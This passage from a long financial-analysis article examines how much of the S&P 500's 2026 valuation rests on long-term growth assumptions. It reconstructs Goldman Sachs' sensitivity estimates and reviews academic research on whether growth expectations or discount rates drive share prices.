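A change in the mix of companies in the index could also raise the terminal share without investors becoming more optimistic. S&P's figures imply that information technology made up about 35% of the index's value in September 2025 and had a terminal share of 83%, compared with 71% for all other sectors combined. If technology's weight had been half as large and yields within each group the same, the index's terminal share would have been 73% instead of 75%. This two-point effect is modest, but it is half the estimated difference between 2009 and 2026.

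The remaining explanation is that companies are investing cash they might otherwise have paid out. According to the Miami Herald, capital expenditure by S&P 500 companies grew 38% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while buybacks grew 1%. Investment by the largest cloud companies is forecast to rise from roughly $400 billion in 2025 to $670 billion in 2026, according to Goldman's figures. If companies had added that extra $270 billion to payouts and share prices had stayed the same, the terminal share in April would have been about 73% instead of 76%.

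All these causes affect the terminal share through the payout yield, so the share reflects only their combined effect. Separating them requires other evidence, such as bond yields, profit forecasts and investment figures, and several of these look quite different in 2026 from how they looked in 2000.

### 2026 compared with 2000

In January, Goldman Sachs' *The S&P 500 Is Expected to Rally 12% This Year* (2026) put the index's forward P/E at 22, equal to its 2021 peak and close to the record of 24 in 2000. By late April it had fallen to about 21. Goldman Sachs' *US Stocks Are Forecast to Rise 6% in 2026* (2026) described this as close to the five-year average, but higher than about 87% of the time over the past 40 years. Goldman's chief US equity strategist considered that level close to fair value, given near-record profits and relatively low interest rates.

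Investors in 2000 were paying about 14% more for each dollar of expected profit than investors in April 2026. The gap was much wider among the largest companies. In September 2025, Fortune reported Goldman's finding that the five biggest stocks had a P/E of 28, compared with 40 in 2021 and 50 in 2000.

Technology companies were also expected to earn a larger share of profits than in 2000. The investment newsletter Yardeni QuickTakes, replying to an earlier Goldman forecast, noted that technology and communications companies made up about 40% of the index, as they had at the dot-com peak. But they now made up more than a third of expected profits, up from less than a quarter in 2000. Their combined P/E was therefore no more than 1.2 times the index's, compared with at least 1.6 times in 2000.

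A forward P/E can mislead if the profit forecast behind it is wrong. The index's profits fell by 31% between 2000 and 2001, from 56.13 to 38.85 per unit of the index, according to NYU Stern's table. At the end of 2000, the index stood at 34 times the profits that companies went on to earn in 2001. In the first quarter of 2026, profits were still growing, up 18% from a year earlier, and in May Goldman Sachs (2026) forecast growth of 24% for the full year, twice its April forecast.

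Goldman Sachs' *Are US Stock Market Valuations Outpacing Fundamentals?* (2026) describes a broader comparison made in July by Dominic Wilson and Vickie Chang, two Goldman researchers outside Hammond's team. They identified four warning signs of a bubble in the late 1990s: a long period of unusually high investment, falling profit margins, companies' growing need to borrow, and a widening US current account deficit, which meant the country relied more on foreign capital.

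Of the four, only high investment was clearly present in 2026. US technology investment had passed its 1990s peak as a share of GDP and had risen more steeply than in the 1990s. The largest cloud and computing companies planned to spend nearly 50% more in 2026 than analysts had estimated six months earlier. But Wilson and Chang judged the boom less broad than the 1990s one, and it had not lasted as long. Profit margins had risen, and the current account deficit had narrowed.

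Corporate debt was the least settled part of the comparison. In January, Goldman's strategists described companies' debts as low by historical standards but rising. They expected the largest technology companies' capital expenditure to reach 75% of cash flow, similar to the share technology companies spent in the late 1990s. By April, their estimate was above 90%. Any further increase would depend more on borrowing. In July, Wilson and Chang still found companies' finances stable overall, because profits had largely kept pace with investment. Companies would find it harder to maintain that stability if profits fell before they could cut spending.

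There were fewer signs of public enthusiasm for risky new shares. Goldman expected about 100 initial public offerings (companies' first sales of shares to the public) in 2026. The Miami Herald compared this with more than 250 in 2021 and nearly 400 in the dot-com era. Speculative trading had grown in 2025 but remained well below its levels in 2000 and 2021. But a few technology companies made up a larger part of the market than ever before, and in April Goldman found that the number of stocks taking part in the rally was among the smallest since the dot-com era.

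Wilson and Chang concluded that a "valuation bubble", in which investors pay too much for each dollar of profit, was less likely than in the late 1990s. They were more worried about an "earnings bubble", in which profits are temporarily too high. When cloud companies buy chips and data-centre equipment, their suppliers book the revenue immediately, while the buyers spread the cost over several years. If spending slows, the suppliers' profits could fall sharply. Investors might then find they had overestimated how long those profits would last beyond the next two or three years.

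Neither forward P/E nor the terminal share would give a clear warning of such a bubble. Inflated profit forecasts make the P/E look lower. Companies that benefit from the boom also have more cash to pay out, which raises the payout yield and lowers the terminal share. Nvidia, the leading supplier of AI hardware, spent $51.8 billion on buybacks in the year to September 2025, up from $34.5 billion the year before. The same weakness was extreme in 2007, when generous payouts held the terminal share down shortly before profits and share prices collapsed.

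### Independent tests for an AI bubble

*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026), a study of the AI market from outside Goldman Sachs, defines a bubble as the part of a price that future cash, discounted at a plausible rate, can't explain. Its measure of "residual exuberance" compares the market price with an estimate of fundamental value based on that cash. If a share trades at $125 and the model's estimate is $100, the residual is large, but the model may have left out something valuable, such as a business the company could enter later.

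When an index has a terminal share of about 75%, most of its estimated fundamental value comes from the period investors disagree about. Wang and Chen therefore propose using several other kinds of evidence too. Statistical tests can detect explosive growth in share prices, meaning acceleration that ordinary random movements would rarely produce. Measures of investor sentiment can track excitement, and comparisons of investment with revenue can show whether spending is paying for itself. None is conclusive alone, since explosive prices can follow real improvements in a company's prospects.

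In May 2026 they judged AI to be a real technological revolution with "localized bubble dynamics". They were most concerned about highly valued private AI developers, application companies with thin profits and speculative data-centre projects. The large listed infrastructure companies had stronger support from revenue. Nvidia, for example, had sales of $81.6 billion in one quarter, including $75.2 billion from data centres.

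The paper reviews existing evidence and proposes further tests, so its conclusion is closer to an informed judgement than to a measurement. It is only partly relevant to Goldman's estimate, because many of the companies that most worried Wang and Chen were private and so not in the S&P 500. Trouble at those companies could still affect the index, since AI developers and data-centre operators buy chips and computing power from listed companies.

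## How far would share prices fall if long-term growth forecasts were cut?

Goldman estimated that each one-percentage-point cut in assumed long-term growth would lower the combined enterprise value of S&P 500 companies by about 15%. That would be a loss of more than $9 trillion, based on the earlier estimates of $60 trillion in share value and $2.5 trillion in net debt. According to Reuters, the same cut would lower high-growth stocks by roughly 29% and low-growth stocks by about 10%.

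Share prices would fall slightly further than enterprise value, because lenders have first claim on a company's cash and shareholders absorb the loss. On those figures, a 15% fall in enterprise value would mean a 15.6% fall in equity value. In *Competitive Advantage Period*, a Morgan Stanley valuation study, Mauboussin and Callahan (2026) put debt at about 15% of US public companies' capital. With that much debt, the same fall in enterprise value would lower share prices by 17.6%.

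### Reconstructing the 15%

The press reports do not give the formula behind these sensitivities. What follows is a reconstruction, using the two-stage dividend discount model.

In that model, the terminal value at the end of year ten is D₁₁/(r − g). Let x stand for r − g in percentage points, so that x is 3 when r is 8% and g is 5%. Suppose growth slows by one point after the year-eleven payout. D₁₁ stays the same, but the gap widens from x to x + 1, and the terminal value shrinks to x/(x + 1) of its former size. It loses 1/(x + 1). Since only the terminal value is affected, the loss on the whole price is:

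loss = terminal share/(x + 1)

GMT Eight gives the terminal shares of enterprise value, so x is the only unknown. For the index, dividing 72% by 15% gives 4.8, and subtracting 1 gives an x of about 3.8. The same calculation gives about 1.9 for high-growth stocks and 4.9 for low-growth stocks. Because Goldman's percentages are rounded, x for the index could be between 3.6 and 4.0.

"Long-term growth" could also mean growth from today onwards, in which case the whole price would fall by 1/(x + 1), and the gaps would have to be much wider to produce the same losses. One way to choose between these readings is to use the constant-growth formula to calculate the terminal share for each gap and compare it with Goldman's. The table uses an 8% discount rate.

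| Companies | Goldman's terminal share | Gap if growth slows after year ten | Terminal share this gap predicts | Gap if growth slows at once | Terminal share this gap predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-growth | 84% | 1.9 | 84% | 2.4 | 80% |
| S&P 500 | 72% | 3.8 | 70% | 5.7 | 58% |
| Low-growth | 59% | 4.9 | 63% | 9.0 | 42% |

If we assume growth slows only after year ten, the predicted share of value from profits beyond that point is within four percentage points of Goldman's figure in all three cases. If we assume growth slows immediately, the prediction is off by 14 points for the index and 17 for low-growth companies. Goldman therefore probably changed only the growth rate after year ten.

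A gap of 3.8 points between the discount rate and long-term growth is wider than the index's payout yield of about 3%, which suggests that Goldman assumed faster growth in the first ten years than later. With a discount rate of 8%, payouts that grow by 7.2% a year for ten years and 4.2% a year after that give a 3% yield, a terminal share of 73% and a loss of 15%. Other combinations also fit. For example, adding one point to the discount rate and both growth rates gives almost the same results.

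The figure for high-growth stocks is harder to accept. With r at 8%, a gap of 1.9 means that payouts grow by 6.1% a year for ever. That is above the yield on US government bonds, which Damodaran uses as a cap on perpetual growth, and far above expected inflation of about 2.5%, which Mauboussin and Callahan recommend. A higher discount rate would raise the implied growth further. Goldman may have let growth fade gradually in its model, in which case the 29% comes from a more complicated calculation that happens to give a similar answer.

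### Why a small gap makes a price fragile

If the discount rate exceeds long-term growth by 3.8 points, each dollar of the year-eleven payout adds $26.32 to terminal value. Cutting the growth forecast by one point lowers that to $20.83. If the gap is 1.9 points, the same cut lowers the figure from $52.63 to $34.48. The proportional drop is larger with the narrower gap because one point is more than half of 1.9 but only about a quarter of 3.8.

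Economists knew of this fragility long before the AI boom. In *Why Does the Stock Market Fluctuate?*, Barsky and De Long (1992) took the discount rate minus the growth rate (r − g) to be about 4 percentage points for the US market. They pointed out that investors can easily change their long-run growth forecasts by about one point, which changes r − g, the denominator in the valuation formula, by about 25%. In an example from Mauboussin and Callahan with a 7% discount rate, raising growth from 3% to 5% doubles the terminal value.

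High-growth stocks are more sensitive because more of their value lies beyond year ten and because their gap is narrower. The narrower gap has the larger effect. With the high-growth stocks' terminal share of 84% and its own gap, the index would lose 17.5% instead of 15%. With their gap and its own terminal share, it would lose about 25%.

By this arithmetic, small changes in long-term growth forecasts can explain large price movements. For a company with the high-growth group's terminal share and gap, a cut of only half a percentage point would lower the share price by 17%, as much as software stocks fell. Nobody can forecast growth after 2036 to within half a point, so investors could have made such a cut without firm evidence, and could reverse it just as easily.

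*When AI’s ‘inevitable slowdown’ comes it could tank S&P 500’s valuation multiple* (Edwards, 2025) reported an earlier Goldman warning about AI, in which the index's multiple would fall by 15% to 20% in the extreme case. The formula gives the same fall for a cut of 1 to 1.5 percentage points in growth after year ten.

### When the slowdown comes

The loss depends heavily on when growth slows. The next table uses the earlier example of a share that costs $100 and will pay $3 next year, with r at 8% and g at 5%. In each row, growth is 4% instead of 5% for the period shown.

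| Period of slower growth | New price | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| From today, permanently | $75.00 | 25% |
| After year ten, permanently | $81.14 | 19% |
| After year twenty, permanently | $85.77 | 14% |
| First ten years only | $92.14 | 8% |
| First five years only | $95.70 | 4% |

A permanent one-point cut in forecast growth removes a quarter of the value that lies beyond the date when the cut begins. If it begins today, the loss is 25% of total value. About 75% of the value lies beyond year ten and 57% beyond year twenty, so the loss is about 19% if the cut begins after ten years and about 14% if it begins after twenty, which is still more than half the loss from an immediate cut.

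A temporary slowdown reduces the share price much less, but most of the loss is still in the terminal value. If growth slows for ten years and then recovers, the share loses $7.86. Lower payouts during those ten years account for $0.97 of this. The other $6.89 comes from later payouts, which grow at 5% again but from a level 9% lower than they would have reached without the slowdown.

Near-term profit forecasts can therefore stay almost unchanged while a share price falls sharply. In *The Math of Value and Growth*, Mauboussin and Callahan (2020) modelled a company whose profit grows by 10% a year for 15 years, after which growth adds no further value. The company earns 20% on new investment, and investors require a 6.7% return. When they lowered its growth to 7%, next year's profit fell by only 2.7%, but the justified P/E fell by 23%, from 32.3 to 24.9.

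### Gains are larger than losses

In the central example, an immediate and permanent cut in growth from 5% to 4% lowers the price from $100 to $75, while an increase to 6% raises it to $150. The gain is twice the loss because the price is inversely proportional to the gap between the discount rate and the growth rate, which goes from 3 points to 4 with the cut and to 2 with the increase. If growth changes only after year ten, the cut lowers the price by 19% and the increase raises it by 38%.

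The press reports give Goldman's sensitivities only for cuts in growth. In the reconstruction, the gain from one extra point of growth after year ten is the terminal share divided by (x − 1), or about 26% for the index and 15% for low-growth stocks. The gain for high-growth stocks is more than 90%, which reflects the formula more than the stocks. Two extra points would push their growth rate above the discount rate, and the formula would no longer work.

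Cutting the index's long-term growth rate by one point lowers its price by 15%, and cutting it by two points lowers the price by 25%. The second point has less effect because the first has already widened the gap between the discount rate and the growth rate.

The asymmetry also appears when growth is not assumed to last for ever. In Mauboussin and Callahan's 2020 model, which limits valuable growth to 15 years, each extra point of growth adds about 2.5 to the justified P/E between 7% and 10% growth, and 4.4 between 12% and 15%. Compounding causes the difference in this model.

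Uncertainty about growth can therefore raise a share's price. An investor who thinks 4% and 6% growth are equally likely should value the share at $112.50, the average of $75 and $150, while an investor who is certain of 5% should pay only $100. If new evidence later showed that growth would be 5%, the price would fall by 11% even though the average forecast had not changed. But the extra value would disappear if the uncertainty led investors to raise the return they require even slightly, from 8% to 8.3%.

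### Slower growth needs less investment

All the calculations so far keep the next payout fixed when growth changes. This is their main weakness, because companies have to pay for growth. Damodaran calls the opposite assumption the "free growth myth", and estimates that about half of all discounted cash flow valuations let a company grow for ever while reinvesting nothing.

The remedy is to let the payout depend on growth. To grow at rate g, a company must reinvest g/ROIC of its profit, and it can pay out the rest. ROIC, the return on invested capital, is after-tax operating profit divided by the capital put into the business. The terminal value becomes:

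terminal value = profit × (1 − g/ROIC)/(r − g)

With a discount rate of 8% and a return on invested capital of 20%, a company growing at 4% reinvests 20% of its profit and pays out 80%. Its terminal value is 0.80/0.04, or 20 times profit. At 3% growth, it reinvests only 15% and pays out 85%, so its terminal value falls by 15%, to 0.85/0.05, or 17 times profit. If the payout had stayed at 80%, the terminal value would have fallen by 20%, to 16 times profit. If terminal value makes up 75% of the share price, the price falls by about 11% when lower reinvestment is taken into account, and by 15% when it isn't.

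The size of the correction depends on how profitable new investment is, as the next table shows for the same cut in growth.

| ROIC on new investment | Terminal value at 4% growth | Terminal value at 3% growth | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20.0 × profit | 17.0 × profit | −15% |
| 12% | 16.7 × profit | 15.0 × profit | −10% |
| 8% | 12.5 × profit | 12.5 × profit | 0% |
| 6% | 8.3 × profit | 10.0 × profit | +20% |

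Slower growth doesn't reduce the value of a company that earns exactly the return investors require, and it raises the value of one that earns less. Mauboussin and Callahan (2026) found that US companies outside finance earned an average of 9.2% on their capital between 1970 and 2024, counting spending on intangible assets as capital. At that return, cutting growth by one percentage point would lower the terminal value by only about 5%. But information technology companies averaged 19.0%, on a narrower measure of capital, so the argument that slower growth does little harm is weakest for the companies investors were most worried about in 2026.

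High returns seldom last for ever, and allowing for this reduces the sensitivity of share prices to growth forecasts much further. Mauboussin and Callahan estimate from historical data that about a fifth of the difference between a company's return and the average disappears each year. They apply this fade rate to a company with a 7% discount rate, 2.5% growth and a 15% return on new investment. If the 15% return lasts for ever, the terminal value is $1,898. If the excess over 7% fades at the average rate, the terminal value is $1,527, barely more than the $1,464 it would be if growth added no value.

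With a growth rate of 1.5% in the same formulas, the terminal value falls by 18% if payouts stay fixed and by 12% if the company invests less but keeps its high return. If the return fades, it falls by less than 2%, and the sensitivity to growth that Goldman estimates would almost disappear.

Damodaran replies that excess returns seem to last much longer than high growth, and some market prices are justified only if they do. Mauboussin and Callahan worked backwards from Microsoft's share price of about $370 at the end of March 2026. To justify it, they had to assume that profit would grow by 11% a year for 17 to 18 years before growth dropped to 2.5% and returns began to fade. Cash from the first ten years made up only a tenth of the company's enterprise value. If the rapid growth ended after ten years instead, their model would value the share at $277, or 25% less. This valuation depends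 heavily on how long Microsoft can keep its advantage over competitors, and hardly at all on the growth rate in the very distant future.

The fall in value also depends on why growth slows. A company that runs out of good projects can return the unused cash to its shareholders, so the correction for lower investment applies in full. A company that loses customers to cheaper AI tools will probably earn less on its new investments too. Suppose growth falls from 4% to 3% while ROIC falls from 20% to 12%. The company then has to reinvest 25% of its profit, up from 20%, and its terminal value drops from 20 to 15 times profit. This is a 25% fall in value, compared with 20% in the simple calculation with fixed payouts.

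*Biases in McKinsey Value Driver Formula Part 1*, an article on a financial modelling website, argues that the corrected formula ignores the extra income that comes from inflation. A company that raises its prices in line with inflation can report higher profit without expanding. If so, slower growth would free less cash than the formula implies, and the loss would be closer to 20% than to 15%. But Damodaran points out that inflation also makes worn-out equipment more expensive to replace, so even this growth has a cost.

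It is unclear from public accounts of Goldman's note whether its model adjusted payouts when growth changed. If it did, the gap of 3.8 points is too wide. With a 20% ROIC and an 8% discount rate, a gap of about 2.9 points would produce the same 15% loss. That is close to the index's actual payout yield, so the reconstruction does not rule out such an adjustment.

### A higher discount rate works through the same gap

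Raising the discount rate r by one point widens r − g as much as lowering growth g by one point. In the central example, the price is $75 with either a 9% discount rate and 5% growth or an 8% discount rate and 4% growth. With a 7% discount rate and 5% growth, it is $150. Equity duration, which is 36 years in this example, implies a change of about 33% in either direction for a one-point move. This estimate is accurate only for small changes and misses that the price rises more when the rate falls than it drops when the rate rises.

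A one-point rise in the discount rate would lower share prices by more than Goldman's 15%, because it reduces the value of every payout, including those in the first ten years. The higher rate also discounts the terminal value more heavily over those ten years. If payouts are fixed and the gaps are those from the reconstruction, a rise in r from 8% to 9% would lower the index by about 21%, high-growth stocks by 35% and low-growth stocks by 16%. Low-growth stocks look much less exposed to a cut in distant growth than to a rise in the return investors require.

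The two rates often move together, which limits how far prices fall. If expected inflation falls by one percentage point, r and g both fall by about a point, so the gap between them and the share price stay about the same. Slow economic growth also tends to accompany low interest rates. Using US data from 1881 to 2020, Mauboussin and Callahan (2020) found that shares were most expensive relative to past profits when inflation-adjusted government bond yields were in the middle of their range. Shares were cheaper when yields were very low, apparently because investors expected weak growth.

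The 17% drop in software stocks could have come from a cut of half a percentage point in forecast growth after year ten, or from investors requiring an extra 0.4 percentage points of return to hold companies whose future had become harder to predict.

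## Do long-term growth expectations really drive share prices?

A valuation formula gives the price that a growth forecast would justify. Actual prices follow the formula only if investors hold long-term forecasts, revise them and trade on the revisions. Hammond's team looked for evidence that they do. GMT Eight reports that long-term growth expectations explain much of the difference in P/E between companies, but much less of the change in P/E from one quarter to the next.

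The team compared companies by their implied long-term growth. A company one standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) above average on this measure had a forward P/E about four points, or 0.6 standard deviations, above average. Recent earnings growth, balance-sheet strength, company size and stable earnings each had roughly a third of that effect, or a little over one point.

In Goldman's data going back to 1990, near-term growth expectations explained about three times as much of the quarterly variation in P/E as long-term expectations did. Changes in the equity risk premium also helped explain short-term movements.

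### Why both results can be true

Suppose investors expect one company to grow two percentage points faster than another for decades, and therefore give it a P/E of 30 instead of 15. That expectation explains the whole gap between their P/Es, but if it stays the same for five years, it explains none of the changes in either P/E during that time.

Analysts' long-term forecasts do change slowly. In Li and Wang's data for the S&P 500 from 1988 to 2019, forecasts of earnings growth over the next year had a standard deviation of 9.6 percentage points, compared with 1.8 for long-term forecasts. Their data imply that the one-year forecast typically changed by about 4.4 points a month and the long-term forecast by about 0.3 points.

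Goldman may also have measured long-term expectations in two different ways. GMT Eight says these expectations have a weak effect over time because long-term forecasts adjust slowly. Implied growth changes whenever the share price does, so a slow-moving measure is more likely to come from analysts. If so, only the strong result uses a measure that contains the share price.

### Implied growth already contains the price

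Under constant growth, the forward P/E equals the portion of profit a company pays out, b, divided by r − g. Rearranging this gives the implied growth rate:

g = r − b/(forward P/E)

With a discount rate of 8% and a payout of 63% of profit, a P/E of 17 implies growth of 4.3%, a P/E of 21 implies 5.0% and a P/E of 25 implies 5.5%. If every company had the same discount rate and payout ratio, ranking companies by implied growth would give the same order as ranking them by P/E, even if investors had chosen the prices at random.

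A positive relationship between implied growth and P/E is therefore partly built into the calculation, though it can be imperfect because companies differ in how much they pay out and in their near-term prospects. Goldman's comparison also gives implied growth an advantage over recent earnings growth, balance-sheet strength and earnings stability, which come from company accounts and do not contain the share price.

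Analysts who infer growth expectations from share prices can also mistake a low required return for a high growth forecast. Suppose two companies will each pay a dividend of $3 per share next year and raise it by 4% a year. Investors require an annual return of 8% from the first, which makes its shares worth $75, and 7% from the second, which makes its shares worth $100. An analyst who applies 8% to both will infer growth of 4% for the first company and 5% for the second, although investors expect them to grow equally fast.

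Goldman's result could still be right, but it is not enough to show that beliefs about growth cause high valuations. A better test needs a measure of expectations that does not come from prices. Most researchers use analysts' forecasts collected by IBES, a financial database. The long-term growth forecasts cover a company's next full business cycle, which IBES defines as three to five years, so they end well before Goldman's terminal period begins. Forecast growth for the S&P 500 has averaged about 12% a year, which is far too high to be a permanent rate.

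### Growth expectations or discount rates?

Economists have argued since the 1980s about whether changes in growth expectations or in discount rates move the stock market. Both sides start from an approximation by John Campbell and Robert Shiller. It splits the logarithm of the price-dividend ratio, which is the share price divided by the past year's dividends, into two sums over all future years:

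log(P/D) ≈ constant + expected dividend growth − expected returns

Distant years count slightly less in both sums. If the ratio rises, investors must expect faster growth or lower returns, unless they expect the ratio itself to grow without limit. This is true even if their expectations aren't sensible.

The case that discount rates drive share prices rests on US data, in which low returns, rather than unusually fast dividend growth, have typically followed high price-dividend ratios. If investors forecast correctly on average, they must have expected and accepted those low returns. Many economists therefore explain booms as periods when investors are less afraid of risk or see less of it.

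Delao and Myers (2021), in *Subjective Cash Flow and Discount Rate Expectations*, used surveys to measure expectations rather than assuming that forecasts are right on average. They combined analysts' forecasts for S&P 500 companies with the returns that finance chiefs at large US companies said they expected. Dividend growth expectations explained at least 93% of the variation in the price-dividend ratio, and earnings growth expectations explained at least 63% of the variation in P/E. Expected returns changed little and were slightly higher when shares were expensive, whereas the discount-rate explanation requires them to be lower.

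Their results also support Goldman's finding about near-term expectations. Between 1976 and 2015, forecasts of earnings growth over the next year accounted for 42% of the variation in P/E. Adding the following year's forecast raised this to 64%. Delao and Myers estimated expectations beyond two years by assuming that short-term changes fade in a regular pattern, so their evidence about the distant future is less direct. Their dividend forecasts start only in 2003.

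Near-term growth forecasts can explain changes in P/E without driving share prices. Suppose an index stands at 2,000 with profits of 100, a P/E of 20. In a recession, profits fall to 60 and the index falls to 1,800. Although the index has fallen, its P/E has risen to 30, and analysts who expect profits to return to 100 have raised their growth forecast to 67%.

Delao and Myers built a model in which investors expect part of any change in earnings to reverse. A forward P/E reduces the problem but does not remove it, because the coming year's profits may also be unusually low or high. For example, Financial Express' *Goldman Sachs sees S&P 500 at 8,700* reports that in 2026 the index's forward P/E fell from 23 to 19 in a year because prices rose more slowly than profits.

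### Li and Wang's evidence from futures prices

Li and Wang measured the market's duration without using growth forecasts. They divided the value of the S&P 500 by the price investors were paying for the next year's dividends alone. That price can be worked out from index futures, which are contracts to buy the index later at a price agreed today, even if nobody trades the dividends separately. This works because someone who buys the index now receives the year's dividends, while someone who buys it through a one-year future does not.

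Suppose the index costs $1,000, the one-year futures price is $1,020 and a safe bond that pays $1 in a year costs $0.96. Buying enough bonds to pay the futures price costs $979.20. The remaining $20.80 is the value of the year's dividends, and dividing $1,000 by $20.80 gives a duration of 48 years. This measure differs from the usual equity duration, but both rise when investors pay relatively more for cash they will receive further in the future.

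The sample covers 384 months, from January 1988 to December 2019. Duration was typically about 56 years, but ranged from 19 in November 1988 to 759 in November 2000. When duration was one standard deviation lower, the predicted return over the next twelve months was 7.7 percentage points higher.

| Measure used to predict the next year's return | Variation explained in the data used to fit it | Variation explained in later data |
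|---|---|---|
| Market duration | 24.8% | 14.6% |
| Price-dividend ratio | 13.8% | 0.4% |

The later data begin in December 1997, and each forecast uses only information available at the time. Market duration also predicted returns better than about twenty other measures that researchers had proposed. But the yearly returns overlap, so the 384 months contain only 32 separate years, including two large crashes.

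To explain the result, Li and Wang looked at how well analysts forecast profits. Analysts' forecasts explained 73% of the variation in earnings growth over the next year, perhaps because companies give guidance about it. They explained only 8% of the variation in the second year and 7% in the third, even with long-term forecasts included. Analysts' forecasts for one year also had almost no relation to their forecasts for the next, so they did not expect an unusually good year to lead to another.

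Li and Wang argue that if investors know little about growth beyond next year, news about that growth cannot explain changes in the value of distant dividends. Dividing that value by the price of next year's dividends removes the effect of the growth that investors do know about. What remains should mostly reflect the discount rate, which would explain why duration predicts returns.

The weak point in this argument is that investors can have strong beliefs about growth they cannot predict. Li and Wang say a rise in duration may come from excessive optimism instead of a lower discount rate. Their regressions offer some evidence of such optimism. After controlling for the one-year forecast, each extra percentage point in analysts' long-term forecast was associated with earnings growth about 2.2 points lower in the second year.

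The duration measure also depends on a small difference between two large numbers, so a slight mismatch between bond and futures prices can change it a great deal. In the example above, raising the bond price from $0.96 to $0.965 increases duration from 48 to 64 years. The duration of 759 years implies that next year's dividends were worth only 0.13% of the index, at a time when companies were paying more than 1% of its value each year. Some of the measure's predictive power may therefore come from conditions in lending and futures markets rather than from how investors valued the distant future.

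### Do long-term forecasts overshoot?

Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2024) give more weight to long-term beliefs in *Belief Overreaction and Stock Market Puzzles*. They averaged analysts' long-term forecasts for S&P 500 companies, weighting each company by its market value, and compared them with later returns in data starting at the end of 1981. High forecasts preceded low returns. The long-term forecasts explained 25% of the variation in returns over the following five years, compared with only 3% for forecasts for the next year.

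They argue that investors overreact. After several years of strong earnings, analysts raise their long-term forecasts too far, and share prices rise with them. Earnings then disappoint and prices fall back. An upward revision of one standard deviation was followed by returns about 12% lower over the next five years. Returns were about a further 16% lower when the forecast had already been one standard deviation above average a year earlier.

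They also tested whether analysts were choosing growth forecasts to justify high share prices. If so, the forecasts should lose their predictive power once the price-dividend ratio is taken into account. That power shrank but remained statistically significant. Adding the forecasts to the price-dividend ratio raised the explained variation in five-year returns from 48% to 52%. Analysts were evidently not just copying prices, although their forecasts added little information about returns.

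In a further test, Bordalo and colleagues removed the part of each return that coincided with revisions and errors in long-term forecasts, then checked how well the price-dividend ratio predicted the rest. The ratio's effect fell by about four-fifths over five years, but much less over one year. This fits Goldman's contrast between short and long periods, since it suggests that long-term beliefs may have a large effect on prices over several years even if they explain little in any one quarter.

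Iachan and Riva (2024), in *Subjective beliefs, disagreement, and market return predictability*, however, found that long-term growth forecasts do not predict returns reliably. When they extended the data to December 2022 and controlled for the market's P/E, based on average profits over several years, the relationship was unstable and P/E was the stronger predictor. In tests that predicted returns from July 2007 onwards using only the information available at each date, long-term growth forecasts helped mainly over short horizons and added little to P/E.

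This weakens the evidence for overreaction more than it weakens the link between growth expectations and prices. If investors raised prices by exactly the right amount when growth prospects improved, their forecasts would not predict unusually low returns. Iachan and Riva found a correlation of 0.68 between long-term growth forecasts and P/E over the full 41 years, with both reaching a peak in the dot-com boom, although the correlation was negative in the first decade.

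Growth forecasts and share prices are correlated, but that doesn't show which causes the other. Aditya Chaudhry argued that prices may influence forecasts as well as the other way round, according to the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business. In a standard model, a 1% increase in a company's expected profit raises its share price by about 1%. In *Do Subjective Growth Expectations Matter for Asset Prices?*, Chaudhry (2022) estimated that a 1% rise in annual growth expectations raises the price by only 0.07% to 0.16%.

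Chaudhry's explanation is that investors buy only a few more shares when they become more optimistic, which has little effect on the price. The estimate became less extreme in the 2023 dissertation of the same title, which put the effect 60% to 90% below that in standard models. If a reduction of that size also applied to growth after year ten, a one-point cut would lower the S&P 500 by 1.5% to 6%, instead of Goldman's 15%. This is a big assumption, because Chaudhry estimated the effect of expectations about annual growth, not permanent growth.

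Finance professionals rely on distant assumptions when they value companies. Decaire and Guenzel, who study how analysts form long-run expectations, cite earlier work in which long-term variables accounted for more than 70% of professionals' valuation targets. That is close to Goldman's 75%, but it describes how professionals calculate target prices. Investors may not act on those targets, or may trade for other reasons.

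### Do investors accept lower returns on distant profits?

Growth forecasts and discount rates are also hard to separate when comparing companies. If investors accept lower returns from companies expected to generate most of their cash far in the future, those companies will have high P/Es even without unusually high growth forecasts.

Gormsen and Lazarus (2023), in *Duration-Driven Returns*, tested this using dividend futures for individual companies. Within the same company, the further away a dividend was, the less its expected return exceeded what its exposure to the stock market would justify. They argue that this explains several well-known patterns in share returns, including the higher average returns on cheap companies and profitable ones, because those companies receive more of their cash soon.

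Goncalves (2021), in *The short duration premium*, also found that companies with cash flows concentrated in the near future earned much higher returns than those with distant cash flows, even among large companies. The companies with near-term cash flows do badly when expected returns change in a way that hurts long-term investors, so their higher returns may compensate investors for that risk.

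But measuring duration has its own circularity, because duration depends partly on the return investors require. In the example with an 8% discount rate and 5% growth, duration is 36 years. If investors required only 7%, it would be 53.5 years, even with the same payouts. Shares with low required returns will therefore appear to have long durations, so a link between long duration and low returns may have nothing to do with when the cash arrives.

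*Is there an Equity Duration Premium* (2022) tests measures of cash-flow timing that exclude discount rates, and finds no overall relation with returns. Companies with later cash flows did worse in recessions and better in expansions. Gormsen and Lazarus partly avoid having to infer timing from share prices by comparing dividends from the same company, since the date of each dividend is known.

If investors accept lower returns on distant cash, Goldman's figures for high-growth companies become easier to believe. With the reconstructed gap of 1.9 points between the discount rate and permanent growth, a discount rate of 8% implies growth of 6.1%, but a rate of 7% implies only 5.1%. Some of the apparent confidence in these companies' growth could therefore be a willingness to accept a lower return.

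### How often does high growth last?

High growth rarely lasts long enough to justify optimistic long-term forecasts. In *The Level and Persistence of Growth Rates* (2003), Chan, Karceski and Lakonishok found hardly more persistence in earnings growth across many US companies than chance would produce. If growth were entirely a matter of luck, half of all companies would beat the median in any year. In an index of 500 companies, about 16 would do so five years in a row, and most likely none would do so for ten.

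Some companies grew very fast for long periods, but investors could seldom identify them in advance. Analysts' long-term forecasts were too optimistic and added little predictive power. Chan and colleagues also found that valuation ratios did not help much. This matters for Goldman's comparison between companies because implied growth is largely a valuation ratio in another form. High implied growth means that investors have priced a company highly, but its profits may not grow much faster than other companies'.

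Analysts are particularly unreliable when their long-term forecasts do not fit their short-term ones. Da and Warachka (2011), in *The Disparity Between Long-Term and Short-Term Forecasted Earnings Growth*, found that shares did poorly, after adjusting for risk, when the long-term forecast was far above the growth implied by short-term forecasts, and did well when it was far below. Analysts later revised their long-term forecasts in a predictable direction, and investors seem to have paid too little attention to the mismatch until then. This is consistent with Goldman's finding that long-term forecasts adjust slowly.

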